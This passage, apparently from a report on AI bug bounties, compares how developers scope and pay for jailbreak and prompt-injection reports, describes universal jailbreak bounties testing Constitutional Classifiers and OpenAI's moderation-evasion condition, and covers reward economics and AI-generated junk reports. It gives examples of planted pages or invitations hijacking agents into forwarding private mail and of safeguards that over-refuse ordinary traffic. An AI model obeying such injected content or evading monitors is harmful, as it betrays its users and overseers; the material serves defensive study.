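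The most common reason for excluding an AI flaw was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight mentions), followed by the view that the behavior was normal for a model (seven) and problems with reproducing the flaw (five). Only two companies, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI's 2023 reason was therefore unusual, and most other companies would presumably have kept their exclusions even if jailbreaks had been easy to fix.

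Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Most incidents involved unsafe content, while the companies concentrated on technical flaws. Because journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, the database probably overstates the share of content problems, which anyone can screenshot, and misses security flaws that companies fix quietly. The comparison still suggests that bounties exclude much of the harm the public notices.

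Microsoft has the most explicit rule. Its Copilot bounty pays for security flaws, including prompt injections that affect someone other than the attacker, but typically not for content-related issues. Researchers can still report those to Microsoft's security team by selecting "AI derived harm" on the reporting form. Microsoft's list of content issues includes information about chemical and biological weapons, encouragement of self-harm, and worse service for some demographic groups. To decide whether to investigate, Microsoft considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available, and how the user interacted with the model. It gives these reports no severity rating, which the Copilot program requires for an award. Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone who jailbreaks one of those models through Copilot may not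 be paid by either company's public bounty.

Meta opened its generative AI features to bounty researchers in 2023 and gave them more detail on the scope in 2024, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). It limits the program to "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models and gives the extraction of training data as an example. A researcher could qualify by getting a Meta model to reveal a stranger's private details from its training data, but not by getting it to praise a massacre. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes Meta's bounties in the same way. Piao and colleagues found that Meta also objected to AI flaws that it could not consistently reproduce.

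Amazon treats the public and invited researchers differently. In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined, it described some problems with model output as questions of responsible use with "no clear application security impact". But it created a bounty for Nova, its family of AI models, that is open to selected researchers and academic teams. CyberScoop reported that this program covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injection. This arrangement lets Amazon pay for jailbreaks without triaging every objectionable answer that the public reports.

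xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, published its rule in a security.txt file, a standard file that tells researchers where to report flaws in a company's systems. xAI asked them to email jailbreaks and prompt injections to its safety team, and directed product security flaws to its bounty on HackerOne. This grouping is odd for prompt injections that leak a user's files, and a researcher with such a report would have a good argument for using the bounty instead. The file had an expiry date of June 2026, so xAI may have changed these instructions since.

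### Paying for bad behavior itself

Twitter held a bounty for algorithmic bias in 2021, and OpenAI ran a red-teaming challenge in 2025 for gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Unlike the invoice flaw, bias, meaning unfair treatment of a group of people, usually becomes visible only when someone compares many results, since a single result may have an innocent explanation. Flaws in a downloadable model differ from the invoice flaw because the developer cannot patch the copies that people already have, though a report can still help the developer warn users and improve later models.

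Some companies have since added bias to the problems their regular bounties cover. Piao and colleagues found that policy changes in 2024 included new bounty prices for specific problems such as bias and the misuse of generated content. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gives researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias, but also describes some AI issues as acceptable behavior for a language model. A sample query helps with triage because the researcher and the company can run the same test and repeat it with one detail changed, such as the traveler's nationality.

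Through HackerOne, IBM invited researchers to attack its Granite models and make them act in unintended ways, offering up to $100,000 in total. IBM Research staff use the reports to generate synthetic examples for training the models to behave better, so a report can be useful even without a patch. One successful attack can produce many examples, which may help the models resist attacks that nobody has reported yet.

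Google wants its in-product feedback for a similar purpose but does not pay for it. IBM's approach weakens the argument that a bounty needs flaws with discrete fixes, although it makes individual reports harder to price. After retraining Granite on examples from dozens of reports, IBM may see the model improve without being able to tell which reports were responsible, whereas a store that fixes a flaw in its invoice page knows exactly what the researcher's report achieved. A limit on total rewards at least makes spending predictable.

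## How bounties for universal jailbreaks are set up

Anthropic and OpenAI set the test for their universal jailbreak bounties in advance, which avoids much of the trouble Google had in judging jailbreaks. Each developer writes a short list of questions its model should refuse and offers a prize for a single method that gets the model to answer all of them.

### From question list to winning report

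The developer chooses an area of harm and writes questions about it that its model should refuse to answer. In a private program, only accepted testers see the questions. They get access to a model with its safeguards switched on and can attack it however they like. A tester who thinks a method works submits it with the model's answers, and the developer checks whether each answer has enough detail to count.

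Suppose a developer wants to stop its model from helping people counterfeit banknotes. It writes ten questions on topics such as the paper, ink and watermark. One tester gets a full answer about ink, but his method fails on the other nine questions, so he has found a narrow jailbreak. Another tester gets full answers to all ten with a single method, changing only the question each time. She has found a universal jailbreak and wins the bounty. Her method would probably also work on an eleventh question.

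The list makes reports easier to assess because the developer has already decided that answers to its questions would be harmful. Staff can rerun a tester's method on the same questions, count the successes, and later try it again on an improved safeguard. If a tester reported only that a chatbot said something dangerous, staff would have to decide how dangerous the text was and whether the problem went beyond one conversation.

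Even with a list, a developer can still face Google's problem of recognizing duplicates. In 2025, OpenAI offered its main prize only for the first universal jailbreak, so it did not have to decide whether a second one was different. Anthropic's current program pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so Anthropic has to judge whether each one is new.

Anthropic's first universal jailbreak bounty used ten questions that the company considered safe to share with testers. Anthropic also recommends using questions that real attackers would need answered. These aims conflict, because the most realistic question may also be the riskiest to give to strangers. The ten questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. When a win requires every answer, whether anybody wins depends largely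 on the one or two hardest questions.

### Why developers pay for universal methods

In its research paper on the safeguards that its bounties test, Anthropic says that a person without scientific training would need reliable answers from a chatbot to carry out a complex and dangerous process, because a beginner can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one. The chatbot must also help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, in enough detail for the beginner to follow. A universal jailbreak provides all of this and in effect gives the user a model without safeguards.

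Anthropic illustrates the point with a simple model in which an attacker must complete every step of a process. It assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, because its most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps in a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6% (1 in 165). With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because the method that works on the first will probably work on the rest.

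Anthropic presents this as an illustration, not an estimate, and the model probably overstates how hard the attacker's task is. Someone who gets a poor answer at step four can ask again, look in a textbook, or manage with partial information. But the basic argument holds for beginners, who need many correct answers and can't easily fill the gaps.

Universal jailbreaks are also easier to pass on. Readers who find one on a forum can use it to ask their own questions, instead of getting the single answer a narrow jailbreak gives. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that others have posted publicly, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats.

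OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model it released that September, that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model based on deep learning. It aims to make an attacker spend considerable time and effort to find one. A bounty fits this aim well because the developer can learn whether skilled people succeed and how long they take.

### Constitutional Classifiers

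Anthropic's programs test Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers that check the user's input and the model's output respectively. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow (such as recipes for mustard) and to block (such as recipes for mustard gas). A language model writes many sample questions and answers of each kind. Anthropic varies them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the results along with a stock of harmless questions. The output classifier scores the answer again with each new token (a word or part of a word) and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. A user may see the beginning of a forbidden answer, but the aim is to stop it before it becomes useful.

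This method lets Anthropic cover a new kind of harm by editing the constitution and generating new examples. It is hard to block enough harmful requests without also refusing too many harmless ones. Anthropic put robustness first in the prototype used in the first bounty, and says it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of a large set of machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

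### Anthropic's programs

In August 2024, Anthropic invited applications to test an unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers. It named cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as fields of interest, but the ten questions it eventually used were all about CBRN.

Anthropic gave these testers more help than a real attacker would get. It described the system's design to them, and for most of the program it told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. This makes sense in a test because a safeguard that holds up against well-informed people should also hold up against similarly skilled people who know less.

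The next challenge was a public demo that ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and an automated grader judged each attempt. Anthropic added prizes on the third day. It did not change the classifiers during the week, which made participants' results easier to compare, although in a real product it would have tried to fix weaknesses quickly.

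The demo also showed that a fixed list of questions isn't enough to define a universal jailbreak. Four entrants cleared all eight levels, but Anthropic judged only one of their methods to be universal. It called another borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the method substantially for some of the others. In the banknote example, a tester may replace "ink" with "paper" but can't write a new attack for every question. Between these extremes, the developer has to decide how much a method can change before it counts as a different one.

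Anthropic (2025) held another private round in May 2025 to test updated classifiers that it had not yet deployed. Testers attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again on CBRN topics. Anthropic was preparing to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of stricter protections that its policy requires for more capable models. The round closed on May 18, and on May 22 Anthropic moved the testers to a new private program that covered the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and other safety systems it might develop.

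The current program appears to have grown out of that one. Anthropic now looks mainly for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems with ASL-3 protections, and the question set covers only biological threats. Accepted testers can submit a report at any time. Anthropic still runs occasional rounds on classifiers it hopes to launch later. It also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects attacks.

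Testers get free access through a model alias, a special name that connects them to Anthropic's latest and most advanced public model and the classifiers that protect it. They may use it only for authorized testing. A tester may need thousands of failed attempts before one succeeds, so charging for access would favor people with large budgets. Since the alias matches the public system, a successful method would probably also have worked for an ordinary user that day. But if Anthropic updates its classifiers, a method that took weeks to develop may stop working before the tester submits it.

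### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's first biology bounty covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse and carry out tasks. OpenAI opened applications on July 17, 2025, and testing began on July 29. To win the main prize, a tester needed one prompt that got the agent to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a clean chat, so testers couldn't use earlier messages to weaken the agent's safeguards. OpenAI offered a smaller prize to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts.

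The second bounty opened for applications on August 25, 2025, and covered only GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and both prizes but added a requirement that the winning prompt work "without prompting moderation". OpenAI did not explain the phrase, which most likely means that the attempt must not set off the systems that check conversations for forbidden content.

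The moderation condition matters when a monitor can flag an answer without blocking it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive topics and a second model that reads them and blocks the most dangerous responses. Accounts that repeatedly cause concern may get a closer review and then lose access. If GPT-5 had similar protections, an attacker who was flagged repeatedly might soon have lost his account. The condition therefore directs testers toward the attacks OpenAI is least likely to notice. But it also excludes some attacks that could do serious harm, because an attacker who gets all ten answers on the first evening may not care about losing his account the next day.

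For the third bounty, which opened on April 23, 2026, OpenAI limited testing of GPT-5.5 to Codex Desktop, an app for its coding agent, so a universal jailbreak in the ordinary ChatGPT app would have been out of scope. OpenAI cut the list to five questions and dropped chemistry. It kept the moderation condition but removed the prize for using several prompts. OpenAI did not say why it chose Codex Desktop. A coding agent can read files and run programs, so its safeguards have to handle more kinds of input than a simple chatbot's.

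If the questions are equally hard, passing a list of five is weaker evidence that a method is universal than passing a list of ten. For example, a method that works on 80% of questions, with each result independent of the others, has about a 33% chance of passing all five and an 11% chance of passing all ten. OpenAI may have compensated for this by choosing harder questions, but outsiders can't check because the questions are secret. The shorter list does take testers and graders less time per attempt.

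In July 2026, OpenAI opened an ongoing program that covers its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubles the main reward. Testing of GPT-5.5 continued under the original rules until July 27, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope. Researchers who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty did not have to apply again. In the announcement, OpenAI described the test as a "predefined biosafety challenge" but did not repeat the moderation condition or give the number of questions, so it is unclear whether the five questions from April were kept.

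OpenAI's public page for the program still named only GPT-5.6 in late October 2026, almost two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had promised to tell accepted researchers about changes in scope, so it may have added the newer model privately. If it did not, those researchers were testing an older model while the public used a more capable one. Anthropic's alias avoids this problem because it points to the latest model.

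OpenAI also looks for universal jailbreaks outside the bounty. Before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, alongside work by human experts. For GPT-6 Astra, it described further automated searches and tests by four private red-teaming organizations. Unlike ordinary users, these organizations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt.

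### The two series compared

The table covers the programs from August 2024 to October 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm covered | Biology and chemistry in 2025, biology alone since April 2026 | CBRN in the private rounds of 2024 and May 2025, chemical weapons in the public demo, biological threats in the current program |
| System tested | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, then GPT-5.6 | Constitutional Classifiers on a succession of Claude models |
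| Timing against release | After deployment for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, not specified for the later models | Before the safeguard's deployment until May 2025, mainly after deployment since then |
| Definition of a win | One prompt gets answers to every question from a clean chat, with a moderation condition in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds | One method gets detailed answers to the question set |

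The timing of a bounty affects what a developer can do with a winning report. When Anthropic tested an unreleased safeguard, it could delay the launch or retrain the classifiers before anyone depended on them. OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited testers, so any universal jailbreak they found was a weakness in a product people were using. Testing after release is still worthwhile because the public version may differ from the one in the laboratory and people keep inventing new attacks. Anthropic now tests both before and after release.

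OpenAI asked for a single prompt in its first three bounties, while Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, which a tester can automate. An approach might involve a long conversation that develops differently for each question. Anthropic's definition is closer to how a determined attacker would work, since attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one prompt. A single-prompt rule is easier to judge and focuses on the attacks that are easiest to copy. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a looser definition that counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

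### What a win leaves out

The requirement that a jailbreak answer every question doesn't account for people who need only one answer. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step of a dangerous procedure needs only a narrow jailbreak that explains that step, although it would score one out of ten. Anthropic's reasons for concentrating on universal jailbreaks are convincing for beginners but much less so for experts, who are fewer but more likely to succeed with a little help.

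OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial results at its discretion, and Anthropic uses a sliding scale based on the detail and accuracy of the answers. Testers therefore have some reason to report a method that works on seven questions out of ten. But a developer can truthfully announce that nobody found a universal jailbreak even if testers got several dangerous answers, as they did in Anthropic's first bounty.

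An attacker can also combine methods, using one for the first six questions and another for the rest. OpenAI's second prize in 2025 covered this. OpenAI removed that prize in 2026, which was probably a mistake, because a set of prompts that together answer every question gives an attacker the same information as one universal prompt. OpenAI could reply that finding several methods takes more work and gives its monitors more chances to notice, but that would justify a lower prize, as in 2025, rather than no prize.

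The bounties' focus on biology leaves out other dangers. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make such weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the relevant questions were about poisons. Some poisons come from living things and might fit into a list of biology questions, but many are ordinary chemicals, which OpenAI's bounty no longer covers. A poisoner may also need only a few answers, so a narrow jailbreak could be enough. The developers' question sets are a poor match for what most of these users asked about, though there is a good reason to put biology first, since a pathogen could kill far more people than a poison.

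A successful jailbreak in biology is also weak evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks in other fields. Anthropic trains its classifiers on particular kinds of content. There may be no such classifier for fraud, so a question about fraud may not require the method that defeats the biology classifier. Conversely, a model's safeguards could withstand every attack on the biology list while its protections against something else are weak.

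Question lists are better suited to chatbots than to agents. Anthropic acknowledged that its first bounty tested a chatbot with preset questions and did not establish how well the classifiers would work in other settings. OpenAI's bounties on ChatGPT agent and Codex Desktop tested products that can take actions, but testers still won by getting answers to questions. An agent could help an attacker analyze laboratory data or compare suppliers over several hours without any single reply looking like the answer to a forbidden question.

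Developers can measure harmful work more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. The private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra had to show that a jailbreak got past OpenAI's policies and left the model able to do the task. They used ExploitBench for this, a set of tasks in which the model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Testers can run an attack on a test computer and see whether it works without hurting anyone. Biology has no equally safe test, because the surest way to confirm that instructions for making a pathogen are correct would be to follow them.

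With a fixed list, testers may also find a method that works on these ten questions and few others, and a developer may end up with classifiers that block these ten and little else. The simplest remedy would be to try each winning method on a second list that no tester has seen. Success on both lists would be much stronger evidence that a method is universal. Neither company mentions such a check in its public rules.

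Finally, the bounties don't reward testers for showing that a safeguard blocks too much. A model that refused every biology question would pass any of these bounties but be useless to a student revising for an exam. Anthropic's prototype passed its first bounty while refusing almost half of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic had to measure refusals separately, on 5,000 real conversations, before it could call the later version practical.

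## How reports are judged and what they earn

In a bounty for universal jailbreaks, testers win by getting answers to a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has no such list and instead sets a minimum success rate for its main kind of report, reports of hijacked agents.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a third-party prompt injection only if researchers can reproduce the behavior at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, and a few trials are a poor guide to how often an attack works.

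Suppose a researcher tries an attack ten times, and its true success rate is 40%. The attack should fail the test, but it may succeed five or more times by luck and appear to pass. If the trials are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(10,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of ten. For p = 0.4, this gives 20% for five successes, 11% for six and about 5.5% for seven or more, so the attack has about a 37% chance of appearing to pass. An attack with a true rate of 60% has an 83% chance of passing, so it wrongly fails about one time in six.

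The table shows the chance that at least half the trials succeed.

| Number of trials | True rate 40% | True rate 50% | True rate 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 37% | 62% | 83% |
| 20 | 24% | 59% | 87% |
| 100 | 3% | 54% | 98% |

With a hundred trials, the test separates the 40% attack from the 60% attack very well. Ten trials take little work, but the result depends heavily on chance. A researcher who runs three sets of ten and submits only the best one has a 75% chance of getting a passing set from a 40% attack. OpenAI's staff can guard against this by running their own trials, preferably fixing the number in advance.

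An attack that works 40% of the time doesn't qualify for a reward, but it is still dangerous. If 1,000 users' agents read a planted page, the attack will hijack about 400 of them. An attack that works 60% of the time does qualify, and would hijack about 600. Failed attempts have almost no downside for the attacker unless an agent warns its user about the planted text. The attacker can also send several messages to the same person. If each message independently has a 40% chance of working, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three will work.

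The best argument for a minimum rate is that triage staff have to see the problem for themselves. Brown and Jaycox described the trouble Google had with failures that might occur once in a hundred attempts. Staff would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure. They would need only six for an attack that works 40% of the time, and 29 for one that works 10% of the time. OpenAI could set its minimum at 10% and still check reports with a reasonable amount of work, particularly if a script ran the trials. The 50% minimum is simple and keeps the number of reports down, but it excludes many attacks that staff could easily reproduce.

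OpenAI's general rules require an attack to work consistently, ITPro reported. For prompt injections, that presumably means at least 50% of the time, a lower rate than most people would call consistent. A more reliable attack may well earn more.

GitHub, which hosts software code, would reject reports of some of these attacks no matter how often the attacks succeed. GitHub's *Raising the bar* says that users are responsible for what they choose to trust, including content they feed to an AI tool that turns out to contain a prompt injection. By that standard, a report of the recipe page that hijacked a browser agent would earn nothing, because the user had asked the agent to read the page. The standard is reasonable for code that people download and run, since GitHub cannot vouch for all of its more than 600 million repositories. But OpenAI's rule suits agents better, because someone who asks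 for a summary of a recipe has not agreed to let the page's author read her mail.

### Grading by degree

A success rate counts each trial as either a success or a failure. That works when an agent either forwards a private message or doesn't, but an answer to a dangerous question can be partly useful. In the banknote example, one answer might only name a kind of ink, while another explains how to mix it. Both get past the refusal, but the second helps a counterfeiter much more.

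Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, with staff grading the answers against an internal rubric to determine how much of the maximum a tester gets. Accuracy is harder to judge than detail, because a model under attack can produce a long, confident answer that is wrong, and only someone who knows the subject will notice. Anthropic's graders therefore need some knowledge of biology, which they would not need to check whether an email arrived.

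Anthropic keeps the rubric private and decides awards at its sole discretion. Secrecy makes it harder for testers to pad an answer with whatever earns points, but a tester who receives a third of the maximum can't easily tell whether the answers were vague or the graders were strict. Publishing a few graded sample answers on a harmless subject would help testers without revealing anything dangerous.

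OpenAI's biology bounty has no stated scale for partial success, so it is closer to pass or fail than Anthropic's. A tester who gets nine answers out of ten can see more easily under Anthropic's system that the ninth was worth the effort.

Google publishes reward amounts for each type of attack and product group. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in standard products, such as AI Studio, Google's tool for building with its models. Reports of attacks that steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in both groups and up to $10,000 in other products.

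At Google, one panel reviews all the rewards and pays the highest amount available under the company's abuse and security tables. If a calendar invitation made an assistant forward a user's private email and then delete the user's appointments, a researcher could report this as data theft, worth up to $15,000, or as an unauthorized change to the account, worth up to $20,000. The researcher should receive the higher amount whichever label she chose.

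OpenAI's safety and security teams can also pass reports to each other, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its announcement to pay the higher of the two rates. The difference can be large, because OpenAI's maximum for security reports is more than thirteen times its maximum for safety reports. Google's rule is fairer to researchers, who often can't see whether the model or the software around it caused a leak. It also gives them less reason to argue about how a report is classified.

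### The highest rewards on offer

The table gives each program's maximum reward and how it has changed.

| Type of report | Maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 (since March 2026) |
| OpenAI, security | $20,000 (April 2023), $100,000 (March 2025), $100,000 or up to $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | $25,000 (until July 2026), $50,000 (since July 2026) |
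| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $15,000 (August 2024), $25,000 (May 2025), $35,000 (current program) |
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (since October 2025) |

SecurityWeek found a $7,500 maximum for safety reports in the program's rules. Pogorelec gives new amounts only for security findings, so that maximum probably didn't change in November.

Even for security, the increase mainly affected rewards below the maximum. OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported. Exceptional critical findings can still earn a base reward of up to $100,000. Other critical flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and the API Platform, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models, can now earn up to $30,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports and pays larger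 bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of a new five-tier loyalty program. A first-time reporter is therefore unlikely to earn close to $172,000.

The gap between safety and security rewards is hard to justify by harm alone. Two flaws could each let a stranger read a ChatGPT user's email, one because a connector fails to check whose mailbox it is opening, the other because a planted message causes the agent to forward the mail. The victims lose the same thing, but the first report might earn $30,000 and the second at most $7,500. A fourfold difference seems too large, particularly for a company that is urging people to let agents into their mailboxes, though OpenAI could answer that the first flaw is easier to fix completely, which would justify some difference.

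Biology jailbreaks earn much more than other safety reports, although both may be equally hard to fix. The possible harm is greater, and a universal jailbreak probably takes much longer to find than a weakness in one connector. OpenAI applied the new $50,000 reward to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, so people already testing the older model had 18 days left to win twice as much as before.

### What researchers usually get

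Most rewards are far below the maximum. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, Bugcrowd showed two rewards averaging $500, according to Quinn. Two reports are too few to establish a typical reward, and the first reports are likely to be easy finds. But the security program had rewarded 417 bugs by then, and over the previous three months it had paid an average of only $590.95, about 0.6% of the $100,000 maximum.

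An average like this mostly reflects minor flaws. In a 2024 version of its security rules, OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for most vulnerabilities. If nine reports earn $200 each and one earns $4,000, the average is $580, though no report earned that amount. OpenAI's November increase should raise the average, although the big increases were for findings of at least medium severity.

Google's early payments appear to have been somewhat larger. It paid more than $50,000 in the first year of its AI bounty, or about $360 per report received. If Google paid only for the one in six reports that led a product team to act, the average payment was about $2,100. Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total for AI-related issues at more than $430,000 by October 2025. Ordinary growth over ten months is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The earlier total covered only generative AI products, so the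 later one may include more kinds of report.

Google also doubles a reward if the researcher donates it to charity, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A well-paid engineer who tests AI products on weekends may value that more than another $500.

### How the payment rules affect testers' effort

OpenAI's 2025 biology bounties offered the main prize only to the first person with a universal jailbreak. If ten equally good teams enter and one is sure to win $25,000, each can expect $2,500, and nine will get nothing unless OpenAI chooses to reward partial results. This rule encourages people to start early and submit as soon as a method works, which helps a developer learn quickly whether its safeguard has a hole. It also caps the developer's costs. But once someone wins, the others have little reason to continue, and a team that has found a different method may never report it.

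Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so testers can still earn rewards after the first one is found, but only the first report of a given method counts as new. A tester with two partly similar methods could earn up to $70,000 if Anthropic accepts them as separate, and up to $35,000 if it doesn't. The tester therefore has a reason to exaggerate the difference, and Anthropic, which makes the decision, has a financial reason to play it down. Ordinary bug bounties have the same conflict, but an engineer can often settle it by checking whether one fix stops both attacks. That test is less conclusive for jailbreaks, since retraining a classifier may stop two methods that have little in common.

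A company can't set rewards in advance for problems it hasn't thought of, so a safety program needs some discretion over payment. But that discretion discourages work on unfamiliar harms, which the case-by-case clause exists to catch. Suppose a researcher can spend 20 hours on a listed account-control flaw, with a 50% chance of earning $1,000, or on an unusual harm that OpenAI might accept case by case. If she thinks the unusual harm has a 10% chance of being accepted, the reward would have to be $5,000 to be as attractive. Most researchers in her position will choose the account-control flaw.

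GitHub gave up most of this flexibility in July 2026, when it announced a fixed amount for each severity level (*Next chapter*, 2026). Ranges had created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff. GitHub can still add a bonus for exceptional work. OpenAI could similarly publish a fixed minimum for any safety report it accepts, including those under the case-by-case clause.

Changes in bounty amounts can also affect when people report. A researcher who expects an increase might delay reporting a flaw for a few months, which leaves users exposed. OpenAI reduced that temptation in November by applying the new ranges to reports still waiting for a decision and paying the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. When GitHub cut its public rewards, it honored the old amounts for reports that arrived before the change.

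### Five dollars an hour

Anthropic's first universal jailbreak bounty offered up to $15,000, and testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it. If it had paid only one full award, the testers would have averaged $5 an hour. For the same hours, they would average about $11.67 at the current maximum of $35,000 and about $16.67 at OpenAI's $50,000.

The $5 an hour is an average. A winner who had worked for 100 hours would have made $150 an hour, and everyone else would have made nothing. Someone deciding whether to enter therefore needs to consider her chance of winning. If she values her time at $50 an hour and expects to need 100 hours, she needs a one-in-three chance at $15,000 to break even. At $35,000 she needs one in seven, and at $50,000 one in ten. As safeguards improve, the chance of success falls, so a developer has to keep raising the prize to make the bounty equally attractive. That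 may be partly why both companies have raised theirs.

A prize is very cheap for the developer. At $100 an hour, 3,000 hours of contract work would cost $300,000, twenty times the prize, and the developer would owe it regardless of what the contractors found. This comparison slightly overstates the bounty's advantage, because professionals would probably work more systematically, and the developer could tell them to test the parts that interest volunteers least. A prize attracts people who enjoy the puzzle, want the recognition or overestimate their chances. Some are excellent, but a developer can't count on them to stay for another 3,000 hours.

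A prize also pays nothing for a careful search that comes up empty, even though the developer learns something from it. Grants can pay for such work, and OpenAI has used them for related research. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects in its first two years, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Companies can also bring in specialists. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to test its defenses alongside its own staff. A sensible developer would use contracts for the tedious searches and prizes for ideas that its contractors might not have.

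### AI-written reports

All these payment rules rely on reports taking some effort to write. That stopped being true for security bounties in 2026, because a person can ask an AI model to look for flaws in software and submit whatever it produces without checking whether the flaws exist.

Good AI-assisted reports have increased too, but they don't necessarily make up for the bad ones. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a month, ten of them valid, and spends half an hour on each. That is five hours of work per valid report. If AI tools add another 400 reports, ten of them valid, the team finds twice as many flaws but works 250 hours instead of 50, or 12.5 hours per valid report. If it can't hire more people, valid reports wait longer.

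GitHub saw a sharp rise in reports that showed no real effect on security. Many had no proof of concept or described attacks that proved unworkable on inspection. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if the researcher says a flaw "could lead to" harm without demonstrating the harm. Researchers may use AI tools, as GitHub does, but must check the results before submitting them. GitHub also asked for shorter reports, since AI-generated filler can obscure the finding. It now gives company merchandise instead of cash for findings that lead to a small fix but have no significant effect on security.

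GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level of severity from July 27, 2026, according to *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb* (Krčmář, 2026). A critical flaw, which used to earn $20,000 to $30,000, now earns $10,000, and a low-severity one earns $250. GitHub pays three to four times as much in a permanent invitation-only program, where critical flaws earn $30,000 or more. Researchers can qualify for it with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can make at most four initial submissions to the public program.

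Cutting small rewards deters junk reports more than cutting large ones, because someone who submits a hundred unchecked reports is hoping that a few minor ones will get through, and at $250 each that is less worthwhile. The limit on submissions is even more effective, because a false report now uses up one of a newcomer's few chances. Before the limit, the sender lost almost nothing by filing one, while GitHub lost about half an hour.

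Google changed its bounty programs one at a time. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), its open-source bounty team complained in March 2026 of reports containing hallucinations about how to trigger a flaw, and asked for stronger proof. In the spring, Google overhauled its Android and Chrome bounties. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, linked the overhaul to a surge of reports, many of them poor, from people using advanced AI tools. Google now prefers a short report with a means of reproducing the bug and little else. A long explanation used to suggest that the researcher understood the flaw, but an AI model can now write one in seconds.

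According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google reduced some individual rewards but still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. If that forecast holds, Google is moving money toward better reports without reducing its total spending.

Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty after October 1, 2026, even though it had asked for stronger proof. Its reviewers could not keep up, and the "vast majority" of automated reports were invalid, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Google made an exception for attacks on the software supply chain, in which someone tampers with code that many other programs depend on. It plans to give an update on the program in the first quarter of 2027. It has directed researchers to its other bounties, some of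 which may receive more invalid reports as a result.

OpenAI raised its security rewards a month after Google's pause, but its quality multiplier and loyalty tiers work much like GitHub's invitation-only program, since they give most of the extra money to people who repeatedly send good evidence. OpenAI's engineers also use the company's own models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, an effort called Defense Factory. If models can do most of the checking, handling a large number of bad reports becomes much less expensive.

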